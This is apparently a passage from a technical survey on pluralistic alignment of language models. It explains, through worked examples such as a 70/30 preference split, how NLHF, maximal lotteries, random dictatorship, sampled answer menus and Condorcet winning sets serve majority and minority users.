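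Liu and colleagues relax the assumption of shared weights by letting a minority of annotators have any rankings, but the rest must still draw theirs independently from one Luce model. If more than half of users have the same favourite answer, it is a Condorcet winner however many other answers the model could give. NLHF therefore gives only that answer, even when a minority consistently prefers another.

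Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery over a set of models using votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a rough check because it compares whole models across many prompts, so it doesn't show how often answers to a single prompt form cycles.

### Lotteries that give a minority a share

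Random dictatorship draws one person at random and adopts that person's favourite answer. Each answer's probability therefore equals the share of users who like it best, so a minority's favourite is sometimes chosen.

Nobody gains by lying under this rule. A person's ranking matters only if that person is drawn, and the rule then gives them whatever they put first. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three answers and strict rankings, any rule that never rewards a false ranking and never gives an answer when everyone prefers the same alternative to it must work this way. It must draw one person, with probabilities that don't depend on the rankings, and give that person's first choice. In 1986 Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg reached a similar conclusion from conditions closer to Arrow's, including a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives for probabilities.

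Under maximal lotteries, a group can sometimes gain by lying about its preferences. In the cycle with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the second group prefers B to C and C to A, but gets A 60% of the time. If its members pretend that C is their favourite, C becomes the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it. They lose a 10% chance of B but no longer risk getting A. If A is worth nothing to them, lying leaves them better off whenever C is worth more than a seventh as much as B.

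Random dictatorship has a different drawback. It ignores what users think of every answer except their favourite. If half the users like A best, half like B best, and everyone considers C almost as good as their favourite, the rule never gives C.

Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery maximises the worst margin across a set of plausible populations, instead of playing the game once for the whole population. In the 70/30 example, if the set includes one population made up only of the 70% and another made up only of the 30%, the lottery gives each answer half the time. In the LMArena data, where groups were defined by prompt language, the robust lottery spread its weight over four models.

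Splitting the probability evenly among groups gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. If someone divides the 30% into two groups that both prefer B, B's probability rises from one half to two-thirds. Random dictatorship avoids this problem because each answer's probability depends on how many people prefer it.

### What the minority's share costs

If the model gives B with probability b, the expected share of users who get their preferred answer is 70% × (1 − b) + 30% × b. The lotteries compare as follows:

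| Lottery | A user who prefers A gets A | A user who prefers B gets B | Users satisfied on average | Win rate against always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| In proportion to support | 70% | 30% | 58% | 44% |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Raising a minority user's chance of getting their preferred answer by ten percentage points lowers a majority user's chance by ten. The average chance falls by four points because there are more majority users. No single-answer lottery can avoid this tradeoff. It is an ethical question whether a chance of getting one's preferred answer is a fair substitute for getting it.

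The 70/30 example is close to the worst case for proportional answering. With a majority share of a, the fraction of users it satisfies is (1 − a)(2a − 1) lower than if the model always gave the majority's answer. This shortfall peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when the majority is 75%. When users are divided 51/49, it is about one point, and the minority's chance of getting its preferred answer rises from zero to 49%. If the model instead gives each answer half the time, the shortfall keeps growing with the majority and reaches 45 points when users are divided 95/5.

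### Learning proportions from comparisons

Pairwise comparisons directly reveal the proportion of people who favour each answer when there are two answers, but may not when there are three or more. Suppose half of one population ranks A first, B second and C third, and the other half has the reverse ranking. In a second population, half rank B first, A second and C third, and the other half have the reverse ranking. Every pair of answers splits 50–50 in both populations, yet A is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the pairwise percentages can always carry out random dictatorship.

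The percentages do limit what the population shares could be. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to each rival, so their share can't exceed A's lowest percentage against any rival. Kim and colleagues use constraints like this to find which shares fit the data and build a policy from them. Their method gives each answer with a probability of at least some positive fraction of the share of users who like it best, and it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. NLHF and RLHF without a KL penalty provide neither guarantee. The developer can also adjust a setting to move the policy gradually toward the Condorcet winner.

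*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted collection of them. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that favour the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 70/30 example, a reward model with weight 0.7 scores A higher and another with weight 0.3 scores B higher. Each reward model has its own policy, and picking a policy at random with these weights gives A 70% of the time. The developer doesn't need to know who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

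The paper proves that about 1/ε reward models are enough to reduce the average calibration error to ε, so halving the error roughly doubles that number. Leaving out extreme reward models barely affects calibration, which could help a developer exclude extreme views. But calibration can't recover information missing from the comparisons, so the same collection would be perfectly calibrated for both of the populations above, even though they have different favourites.

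In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the NLHF game but change its payoff from t, the share of people who prefer one answer to another, to a function Ψ(t). They prove that the game always selects a Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if the payoff for winning a majority is at least as high as the payoff for a tie, and the payoff for losing a majority is lower than for a tie. NLHF therefore still selects the Condorcet winner when the preference model's percentages are inaccurate, as long as it gets each majority right. But under any payoff that meets these conditions, the model never gives the answer the 30% prefer.

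They then ask whether some other payoff could make the policy match a chosen target, such as giving each answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its Bradley–Terry reward. In the 70/30 example, this target is 70% A and 30% B. They prove that no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from comparisons guarantees a unique solution that matches the target, even if the population's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Counting ties as full wins produces the 70/30 split, but the payoff then jumps at a tie, so it isn't smooth. This method also fails with three answers whose Bradley–Terry targets are 50%, 30% and 20%, because those probabilities no longer give the best worst-case win rate.

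### How much average utility is lost

Counting satisfied users ignores how much each of them cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore measure average utility. Each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, which the developer can't see. Users choose between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities. If a user's utilities for two answers differ by d, they pick the one they value more with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s·d)). A larger s means choices follow utilities more reliably.

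The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations. If there is a limit on KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy must respect it too. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data but only one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

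D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. To prove this, they construct a population where a small minority gets utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The majority gets a tiny utility from every answer except the special one. The group sizes make every comparison split 50–50, so no method can tell which answer is special, although it has by far the highest average utility when s is large.

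NLHF achieves exactly this bound. The proof is short:

1. The NLHF policy has a win rate of at least 50% against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. The curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities lies between straight lines, so win rates limit how far apart the two policies' average utilities can be.
3. The ratio of the steepest to the shallowest slope of these lines is D(s), so the best policy's average utility is at most D(s) times that of the NLHF policy.

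For s = 5, D(s) is about 2.5, which guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable average. The bounds for RLHF are worse:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | D(s), about s/2 for large s | D(s) |
| RLHF | at least about s for large s, and at most D(s)² | can grow exponentially with s |

RLHF can do so badly under a KL limit because its rewards depend on which comparisons the developer collected. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that the starting model almost never gives. The limit prevents training from making c common, so training effectively chooses between a and b. A tiny minority strongly prefers b to c, which gives b a higher fitted reward than a, although a has a much higher average utility. NLHF avoids the error because it compares a with b directly.

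These guarantees concern average utility, so they don't protect individual groups. If every user in the 70/30 example gets utility 1 from their favourite answer and 0 from the other, always giving A achieves the highest possible average, 0.7, but leaves the minority with 0. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) observe in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that NLHF's guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. They measured the consequences using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.12 when each coffee was equally likely to be chosen. NLHF raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

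Giving every answer an equal chance did worse in the second test, where a language model playing various personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.74 with equal chances and 1.36 under NLHF, partly because two of the six answers were wrong and, with equal chances, were as likely to be chosen as the other four.

Brodkey and colleagues' own method did best in both tests, scoring 1.08 for coffee and 1.07 for the sky question. It learns one policy that gives different lotteries to people in different groups, even when the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the data grow. In the 70/30 example, the policy could give A to one group and B to the other, but only if the system can identify each user's group. If the information about users is unrelated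 to their preferences, no method can improve on NLHF's worst-case bound.

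## Proofs about drawing several answers and letting the user choose

Suppose most users want answer A and a minority want B. A model that gives one answer can raise the chance of B only by lowering the chance of A. Drawing several answers and letting the user choose weakens this conflict. If the model gives A and B equally often, every user has a 50% chance of getting the answer they want with one draw. The chance that at least one draw is the answer they want rises to 75% with two draws and 97% with five.

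Most prompts have far more than two possible answers, and a model that sampled evenly from all of them would mostly produce answers that hardly anyone wants. Cai and Zheng study what a menu of k sampled answers can guarantee, no matter how many answers are possible.

### The guarantee

They compare the menu with a rival policy that gives one answer. The menu wins if a randomly drawn user likes at least one answer on it as much as the rival's answer, or more. Their main theorem is that for every k there is a policy π_k for which

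win rate of k draws from π_k against one draw from π′ ≥ k/(k+1)

on every prompt and for every rival policy π′. The bound is 50% for one answer, 75% for three, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine. Because it approaches 100% as k grows, Cai and Zheng say that these policies achieve asymptotic universal alignment. The right policy depends on k, so a developer has to choose the size of the menu before training.

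Any policy that gives every possible answer some chance will approach 100% as the menu grows. But a policy that picks uniformly from a million answers would need a menu of about 2.3 million to have a 90% chance of including a particular one. The theorem is useful because its bound, k/(k+1), doesn't depend on the number of possible answers.

### How the proof works

If we draw k + 1 answers from any policy, each is equally likely to be the best for a given user, so the last is strictly better than all the others with probability at most 1/(k+1). The probability is lower if answers can tie for best. Therefore, with probability at least k/(k+1), the first k draws include an answer at least as good for that user as the last one.

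This holds for every policy, even one that produces nonsense, because it only compares the policy with itself. A different rival may do much better. If a model always answers A, the 30% of users who prefer B will choose a rival that always answers B, however many copies of A the model shows. The proof needs a policy against which no rival does better than the policy itself would, and Cai and Zheng use a game to find one.

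The game has k + 1 players. Each chooses a policy and draws one answer from it. A player wins if a random user strictly prefers that player's answer to all k others, and nobody wins if two players are tied for best. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The rules treat all players alike, and players may randomise. John Nash proved in 1951 that such a game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy, π*, and no player can win more often by switching.
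2. When everyone uses π*, each player wins with probability at most 1/(k+1), by the counting argument above.
3. A rival policy is just a player who has switched. It therefore beats k draws from π* with probability at most 1/(k+1), and the menu does at least as well in all other cases.

For k = 1 this is the NLHF game, apart from the treatment of ties, which turns out to matter a great deal.

Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, had already proved the same bound for users who rank the answers. Cai and Zheng write that they learned of this only after the conference version of their paper. The earlier proof uses a game in which one player draws a menu of k answers from a policy and the other draws a single answer. The main step shows that the menu player never needs to pick a policy at random. For example, a player who tosses a coin to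 choose between "always A" and "always B", then draws two answers from the chosen policy, gets the menu AA or BB. Drawing each answer separately from the average of the two policies gives a menu with both A and B half the time, and never does worse on average. Charikar and colleagues call the resulting policy a stable k-lottery, which is a maximal lottery when k = 1.

### Why no method does better in general

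Suppose there are m possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. Take a menu of k answers and some answer y that isn't on it. In a random ranking, y comes out ahead of all k with probability at least 1/(k+1). The model can't put every answer on every menu, and since each menu has only k places, some answer must appear on at most a fraction k/m of them. Against a rival that always gives that answer, the menu's win rate is at most

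k/(k+1) · (1 + 1/m).

With three answers on the menu and 1,000 possible answers, the limit is 75.1%. This limit applies whatever the training method, even if the model composes the whole menu at once.

Cai and Zheng give another example based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to menus of several answers. The chance that a user prefers one menu to another is the sum of e^r over its answers, divided by the sum over both menus, where r is the user's reward for an answer. If everyone gives all answers the same reward, any menu of k answers beats a single answer k/(k+1) of the time. This holds even if the menu repeats one answer k times, because each copy adds its own e^r to the sum. A high win rate under Plackett–Luce preferences therefore doesn't show that a menu is varied.

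In both examples the population has no structure. Real users agree about many things, so the bound can be far too pessimistic for them, as it is in the 70/30 example.

### The 70/30 example

Let the model give A with probability p on each draw. If identical answers count as a win for the menu, as they do in Cai and Zheng's model of users with rankings, the menu can lose in only two ways:

- against a rival that always gives A, it loses when the user prefers A and no draw was A, which has probability 0.7 · (1 − p)^k;
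- against a rival that always gives B, it loses when the user prefers B and no draw was B, which has probability 0.3 · p^k.

At the equilibrium these are equal, so the odds of A to B are

p / (1 − p) = (7/3)^(1/k).

| Answers on the menu | Chance of A on each draw | A user who prefers A sees A | A user who prefers B sees B | Worst-case win rate | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 70% | 30% | 0.790 | 0.500 |
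| 2 | 0.604 | 84% | 63% | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.570 | 92% | 81% | 0.944 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.542 | 98% | 95% | 0.986 | 0.833 |

Always answering A has a worst-case win rate of 0.70 at every menu size. As the menu gets longer, the equilibrium moves toward giving A and B equally often, because a few draws of A are enough to serve the majority.

The equilibrium shows fewer users their preferred answer than is possible. With two draws, the policy that maximizes this share gives A 70% of the time, and 79% of users find their preferred answer on the menu, compared with 78% at the equilibrium. But a minority user's chance of finding their preferred answer is 63% at the equilibrium, compared with 51% under the maximizing policy.

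Menus also help when majorities form a cycle. In the three-group cycle of A, B and C, the lottery that picks each answer a third of the time has a win rate against any fixed answer of 67% with one draw and 81% with a menu of two, again counting ties as wins.

### Drawing repeatedly from an NLHF policy

Cai and Zheng argue that drawing more answers from a model trained with NLHF may achieve almost nothing. In their example, slightly more than half of users prefer one of two answers. NLHF always gives the majority's answer, so a hundred draws produce a hundred copies of it. If the split is 51/49, the win rate against the other answer stays at 51% no matter how many answers are drawn.

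This example depends on a different tie rule from the one in the table. NLHF normally counts an answer compared with itself as half a win. If ties count as full wins in the 70/30 example, the best policy for a single draw gives A with probability 0.7, and drawing more answers from it does raise its worst-case win rate, from 79% with one draw to 85% with two and 95% with five.

Developers train NLHF with ties scored as one half, so the collapse is a real concern. But a fair comparison should use the same tie rule for both games. Under the rule Charikar and colleagues use, a user whose favourite appears on both sides picks among all the copies with equal probability, so a menu with two copies of A beats a single A two-thirds of the time.

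Under this rule, Cai and Zheng's approach also never gives the minority its preferred answer in the 70/30 example when k = 2. Suppose the first draw was A and the rival gives A. If the second draw is also A, the menu wins 66.7% of the time. If it is B, the menu wins with everyone who prefers B but only half of those who prefer A, for a total of 0.3 + 0.35 = 65%. Drawing A again gives the higher win rate, and the optimal policy always gives A.

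With three draws, including B starts to raise the win rate. Two copies of A and one B win 76.7% of the time against A, while three copies of A win 75%. The optimal policy gives A on about 88% of draws, so B appears on about 32% of menus. When ties count as wins, B appears on 81% of menus.

The optimal policy also depends on the size of the majority. With two draws and ties split evenly, it gives the majority's answer 53% of the time when users divide 51/49, 80% of the time when they divide 60/40, and always once the majority reaches two-thirds. So the approach improves on NLHF for close splits, even at k = 2. When users divide 95/5, the smaller group's answer doesn't appear until the menu has 20 places. If ties count as wins, that answer appears on 89% of menus with five places.

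Two drafts of the same answer from a language model rarely match word for word, so exact ties hardly ever happen. Suppose A and B can each be worded in thousands of ways, and users' preferences among the wordings are random. Two drafts of A then compete with each other much as if ties were split evenly. With two draws, there is an equilibrium that gives only versions of A, even under Cai and Zheng's own rule. To get the 60/40 policy in the table, a developer would have to treat all versions of A as one answer, which requires a way to decide when two texts have the same meaning.

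The choice of rule still matters with many draws. Charikar and colleagues prove that if a share s of users ranks an answer first, a stable k-lottery gives that answer a probability of at least s, minus an error that shrinks roughly as √(log k / k). These shares add up to 100%, so for a fixed set of answers the lottery approaches random dictatorship as k grows. In the 70/30 example, the policy therefore approaches 70/30 as the number of draws grows under even splitting, whereas it starts at 70/30 under Cai and Zheng's rule.

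Random dictatorship itself doesn't meet the guarantee for short menus. If 1,000 users each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice, three draws from random dictatorship show the favourites of at most three people. At least 997 would prefer the shared second choice to anything shown.

### Menus composed as a whole

Independent draws can produce the same answer twice. In the 70/30 example, two draws at the equilibrium leave out either A or B about half the time, while a model that chose both answers together could always show A and B and satisfy everyone.

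The idea of randomising over whole menus came from voting theory. In *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved that for any committee size K, there is a lottery over committees such that, for any single candidate, on average less than 1/K of voters prefer that candidate to everyone on the committee. Such lotteries also help prove results about fixed menus, as in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) and some of the work behind *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026).

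Cai and Zheng adapt this result to language models. If the menu's designer knew the rival's policy, k draws from it would win at least k/(k+1) of the time. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, implies that the designer can do equally well without knowing the policy. But this may require drawing a complete menu at random rather than drawing each answer independently. Such a distribution over menus is hard to learn, because 1,000 possible answers can fill five places in 10¹⁵ ways and standard training methods produce one answer at a time. Independent draws are also faster, because a provider can generate them in parallel.

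Charikar and colleagues give an example in which drawing two answers independently can do worse than choosing them together. A large number of answers are arranged in a circle, and each user likes the answer at their own position best, then the next one clockwise, and so on round the circle. A menu of two answers from opposite sides, rotated at random, wins about 75% of the time against any single answer. Two independent draws can't guarantee more than 67%, since they sometimes land close together. Both methods have the same worst-case bound over all populations, but choosing the answers together may do better on a particular population.

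### Small groups can still be left out

The guarantee averages over users. If a policy never gives some answer, a rival that always gives it wins with every user who likes that answer best. A policy that meets the guarantee must therefore include every answer that is the favourite of more than 1/(k+1) of users, but it can leave out the favourites of smaller groups. Cai and Zheng give the borderline case, in which exactly k/(k+1) of users prefer A, the rest prefer B, and always answering A meets the guarantee.

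In the 70/30 example, always answering A satisfies the guarantee for menus of two, because 70% is more than two-thirds. The equilibrium policy in the table includes B at that size, but the theorem doesn't require it. A group of 5% is guaranteed inclusion only when k is at least 20, and a group of 1% only when k is at least 100.

Even then, "included" may mean very little. Suppose a share s of users has the same favourite answer. A rival that always gives this answer wins over all of them whenever it is missing from the menu. The guarantee therefore limits the fraction of menus without it to

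1 / (s · (k+1)).

For the 5% group and a menu of 20, this limit is 95%, so the theorem guarantees these users their favourite on only about one menu in twenty. Guaranteeing it on 90% of menus would take 199 answers per menu for this group and 33 for the 30% group. Particular equilibria can do much better, as the table shows, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee this.

A win rate near 100% also doesn't mean that nearly everyone gets their favourite. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a favourite answer that suits nobody else, and all of them rank the same general answer second. If a model always gives the general answer, at most one user will prefer any given rival answer, so the model's win rate is at least 99.9% even though nobody gets their favourite. In a summary for general readers, Cai and Zheng write that their approach can get "closer and closer to satisfying almost everyone". The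 theorem supports this in the sense that no other single answer would please many users more than the menu does.

### Rivals with several answers, and shorter menus

Part of the guarantee comes from comparing k answers with one. Any policy that draws k answers reaches a win rate of k/(k+1) against a single draw from itself, so 75% for three answers is what we would expect against one answer from an equally good policy.

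Cai and Zheng also consider a rival that draws l answers independently from a policy of its own. The best possible guarantee is then

k / (k + l).

By the same counting argument, if all k + l answers come from one policy, the user's favourite is among the first k with probability k/(k+l), so the guarantee is again 50% when k = l. The result covers many kinds of preferences, including rankings and Plackett–Luce, but it assumes that a user's opinion of an answer doesn't depend on which other answers are offered. It would not hold if, for example, an extreme answer made a moderate one look better.

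A rival that chooses its l answers together, instead of drawing them independently, can be harder to beat. Each of its answers wins against the equilibrium menu with probability at most 1/(k+1), so together they win with probability at most l/(k+1). For k = 10 and l = 5, the menu wins at least 55% of the time, compared with 67% against independent draws. A menu twice as long as the rival's wins more than half the time. The best guarantee for this case is still unknown.

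Users may also see fewer answers than the developer planned for, perhaps because they stop reading. If a policy meets the guarantee for k draws and the user sees only j of them, its win rate against a single answer is still at least j/(k+1), because each extra draw adds on average no more than the one before it. A policy trained for five answers guarantees only 33% when the user sees two, half of the 67% that a policy trained for two could guarantee. The loss is much smaller in the 70/30 example, where the policy for five draws has a worst-case win rate of 85% with two draws, compared with 89% for the policy designed for two. With a single draw it falls to 68%, slightly below the rate for always answering A.

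### The user has to choose well

All these results assume that the user, or a small model acting for the user, picks the best answer on the menu. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read many answers and that an automatic selector can make mistakes. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) also says that picking the best of N answers becomes impractical as N grows. How well people choose in practice has to be tested empirically, but the 70/30 example shows how much the results depend on it.

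A user who picks at random from the menu is no better off than with a single draw. At the two-draw equilibrium, 54% of users would get the answer they prefer if they picked at random, and 78% would if they picked perfectly. If the model always answers A, 70% do. If users pick correctly some fraction of the time and at random otherwise, that fraction must exceed about two-thirds for the menu to satisfy more people than always answering A. The minority gains from the menu however well users pick, because it never gets its preferred answer when the model always answers A.

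### Training such a policy

The proof shows that a suitable policy exists, but finding it is harder than solving the NLHF game. With more than two players, self-play is not guaranteed in general to converge to an equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove that if all players improve their policies by gradient ascent and the process converges, it reaches a symmetric equilibrium, but they don't prove that it converges.

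They also analyse learning rules with vanishing regret, under which a player eventually does almost as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed policy. After T rounds, the developer picks one of the T policies at random and draws the whole menu from it. The shortfall from k/(k+1) shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The drawback is that the developer has to keep every version of the model.

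A more practical method starts from the contest between k draws and l draws. Although the two sides have different numbers of answers, Cai and Zheng show that they can share one policy throughout training, because an adjustment that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount. COMAL, an existing algorithm for training language models with games, converges to an optimal policy in this setting, though the proof gives no rate of convergence. For each answer the model samples, the algorithm estimates how often that answer, together with k − 1 other draws, beats l further draws. It therefore rewards an answer for what it adds to a set of answers rather than for being the most popular on its own.

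For users with rankings, this convergence result assumes that ties are broken at random. The optimal policy in the 70/30 example with k = 2 and l = 1 is therefore to always answer A. A developer who wanted B among the answers would have to train for at least three answers or count ties differently.

Another difficulty is that pairwise comparisons don't always show how well a menu would satisfy people. Every pair splits 50–50 in both of the populations described earlier, one divided between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and the other between B, A, C and C, A, B. A menu of A and C satisfies everyone in the first population at least as well as B would, but only half of the second. To train for menus of k answers, a developer needs to know how often people prefer another answer to every one of the k answers on a menu. Rankings of up to nine answers by one person, like those OpenAI collected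 for InstructGPT, contain this information for menus of up to eight, but the developer loses it by splitting the rankings into separate pairs.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) also trains language models with a many-player game, but it scores each player by its average win rate against the others, taken one at a time. Cai and Zheng point out that the NLHF policy is an equilibrium of that game too, so adding players brings no theoretical gain for menus. In the 70/30 example, every player could still always answer A. A player gains from serving the minority only when its answer has to beat all the others at once.

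Cai and Zheng's paper contains no experiments with language models. They expect the extra sampling to be manageable for moderate k and leave the tests to future work. No independent test or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

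## Proofs about a fixed menu shown to everyone

Drawing each answer independently wastes menu places on duplicates, while a menu that always shows A and B satisfies everyone in the 70/30 example. A developer could therefore have the model write the whole menu as one output and show everyone the same menu.

When many answers are possible, a menu must be very long to include everyone's favourite. Voting theorists have therefore asked how short a fixed menu can be if it just needs to ensure that no other answer would beat it in a majority vote, whatever users prefer.

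### Condorcet winning sets

Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine posed this question in 2011. They call a menu of answers a Condorcet winning set if, for every answer outside it, at most half of users prefer that answer to everything on the menu. More generally, a menu is α-undominated if, for every answer outside it, at most a share α of users prefer that answer to everything on the menu. Some papers require strictly less than α, which matters only in borderline cases.

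A Condorcet winner is a winning set of size one. The three-group cycle of A, B and C has no Condorcet winner, but any two of its answers form a winning set. If the menu shows A and B, only the third of users whose favourite is C prefer C to both.

*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger example, with six users and six answers arranged in a ring. The first user ranks the answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the second ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and so on. Whichever single answer a model gives, five of the six users prefer the same alternative. But if the menu shows answers 3 and 6, at most two users prefer any given other answer to both.

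Two answers aren't always enough. Suppose A, B and C each come in many versions, and the three groups rank the letters as in the cycle. Within each letter, the versions form a ring like the one above, and users in every group are spread evenly around it. For any version, there is then another version of the same letter that nearly everyone prefers. Every menu of two fails:

- If it shows two versions of A, two-thirds of users prefer any version of C to both.
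- If it shows one version of A and one of B, two-thirds of users prefer A to B, and nearly all of them prefer another version of A to the one shown.

The same reasoning applies to any other pair. With five versions of each letter, some outside answer wins 53% of users against any pair, and with more versions the share approaches two-thirds. A similar construction shows that for menus of k answers, no general guarantee can be better than 2/(k+1).

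### From 32 answers to five

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proved that the required menu size grows at most logarithmically with the number of possible answers. If there are no ties, some answer must win a majority vote against at least half of the others. The developer puts that answer on the menu, discards every answer it beats, and repeats with the rest. A million possible answers would require at most 20 places on the menu.

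*Approximately Stable Committee Selection* implied a limit of 32 places, no matter how many answers are possible. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues reduced this to six, and Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) reduced it to five in *A Few Good Choices*.

These limits are possible because different users can prefer different answers on the menu to an outside answer. The logarithmic argument instead requires a single answer on the menu to beat the outside answer in a majority vote, which no fixed number of places can guarantee. Even if the menu answer needs only 49% of the vote, the lowest limit that Song and colleagues cite is 3,927 places.

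### Why five answers suffice

*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* gives a short version of the proof. The proof starts with a probability distribution over answers and defines a user's rank for an answer as the probability that they prefer it to one drawn at random from that distribution.

For example, suppose the distribution gives answers a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and a user prefers them in that order. The user's rank for a is 0.8, because 80% of random draws are worse than a. The ranks for b, c and d are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.

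The first part of the proof finds a distribution under which no answer ranks high for many users. Specifically, for a chosen threshold t between 0 and 1, the share of users who rank any given answer above t must be at most 1 − t. The distribution gives probability only to the answers that the most users rank above t. Changing the probabilities changes the ranks, but Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists.

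For any one user, a randomly drawn answer ranks above t with probability at most 1 − t, so on average a drawn answer ranks above t for at most a share 1 − t of users. The draw includes only answers that rank above t for the largest share of users any answer can reach, so no answer ranks above t for more than a share 1 − t of users.

The second part draws a menu of k answers from this distribution. An answer "covers" a user if every answer they prefer to it has a rank above t. With t = 0.67, b covers the user in the example, because the only answer they prefer to b is a, which has rank 0.8. Answer c doesn't cover them, because they prefer b to c, and b's rank of 0.5 is below t.

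One draw covers a given user with probability at least 1 − t, so all k draws miss that user with probability at most t^k. The expected share of users left uncovered is therefore at most t^k, so at least one possible menu leaves no more than that share uncovered. The developer can show this menu to everyone without drawing again.

Now consider any answer outside the menu. The users who prefer it to everything on the menu are either uncovered, which is at most a share t^k, or covered. If they are covered, the outside answer must rank above t for them, which is true of at most a share 1 − t. The total is therefore at most

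1 − t + t^k.

The best threshold is t = k^(−1/(k−1)). For five answers, it is about 0.669, and the two parts are 33.1% and 13.4%, which add up to 46.5%. This is less than half, so five answers are always enough. The older method of Charikar, Lassota and colleagues gave 52.6% for five answers, slightly too high to guarantee a majority.

Song and colleagues' original proof obtains the distribution from an imaginary market. Each user has a random budget and faces personal prices for the answers, and a seller chooses the mix of answers that brings in the most money. In equilibrium, the sum of all users' prices for any one answer can't exceed their total expected budget, so only a limited share of users can face a high price for it. This limit plays the same role as the limit of 1 − t.

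Both proofs show that a suitable menu exists, but Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a practical method for computing the distribution. As with random menus, pairwise comparisons may give the developer too little information to choose the menu.

### Are three answers enough?

As of autumn 2026, nobody had proved whether the smallest number of answers that always suffices is three, four or five. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues conjecture that the limit of 2/(k+1) can always be achieved, which would mean that three suffice. Colinot and Newman (2026) describe the exact number as open in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*. They prove that the question is equivalent to one about directed graphs (networks of one-way links), so a counterexample in either setting would disprove the conjecture. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists constructing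 a population that needs at least four answers as an unsolved problem.

Computer searches support the conjecture. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026), in *MILP the Gap*, describe a population by the share of users with each possible ranking, so their results hold for any number of users. They prove that three answers always suffice when at most eight are possible. With a menu of two, the share of users who prefer an outside answer can first reach exactly half when there are six possible answers, and it can reach 52.4% when there are seven.

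The guarantees are also much better when a prompt has few possible answers. With only six, some menu of three ensures that at most 33.3% of users prefer any given answer left off the menu to all three on it, compared with 61.5% under the general bound. If a developer can sort a model's many possible responses into a few distinct positions, and users care little about differences within a position, the developer may need a shorter menu than the five-answer theorem suggests.

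Preferences with a simple structure help too. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) places users and answers on a plane, for example with economic views on one axis and social views on the other. Each user prefers the closest answer. With straight-line distance, four answers are always enough.

The proof uses an earlier geometric result that four points can be placed so that every convex region containing more than half of the users contains at least one of the points. The developer replaces each point with the nearest available answer. The users who prefer a given answer outside the menu to every answer on it lie in a convex region that contains none of the four original points, so they can't be a majority. The result is useful only if two dimensions capture what users disagree about.

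### Fixed and random menus

Random menus have a stronger worst-case guarantee than fixed ones. As the previous section explained, k independent draws from a suitable policy can limit the share of users who prefer any given rival answer to 1/(k+1) on average. The table compares this limit with the guarantees for fixed menus.

| Answers on the menu | Fixed menu, proved limit | Fixed menu, best limit possible | Random menu, average over draws |
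|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Better proofs could lower the first column of percentages, but not below the second, which is already twice the limit for random menus. This gap between fixed and random menus comes from when the outside answer is chosen. A critic can look at a fixed menu and then name the outside answer that does best against it. With a random menu, the critic must name an answer before the draw, and the guarantee averages over all the menus that could be drawn.

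Once drawn, a random menu can lose to an outside answer just as a fixed one can. In the example where A, B and C each come in many versions, a majority prefers some outside answer whichever pair the model draws. That answer changes from draw to draw, so no single answer wins too often on average.

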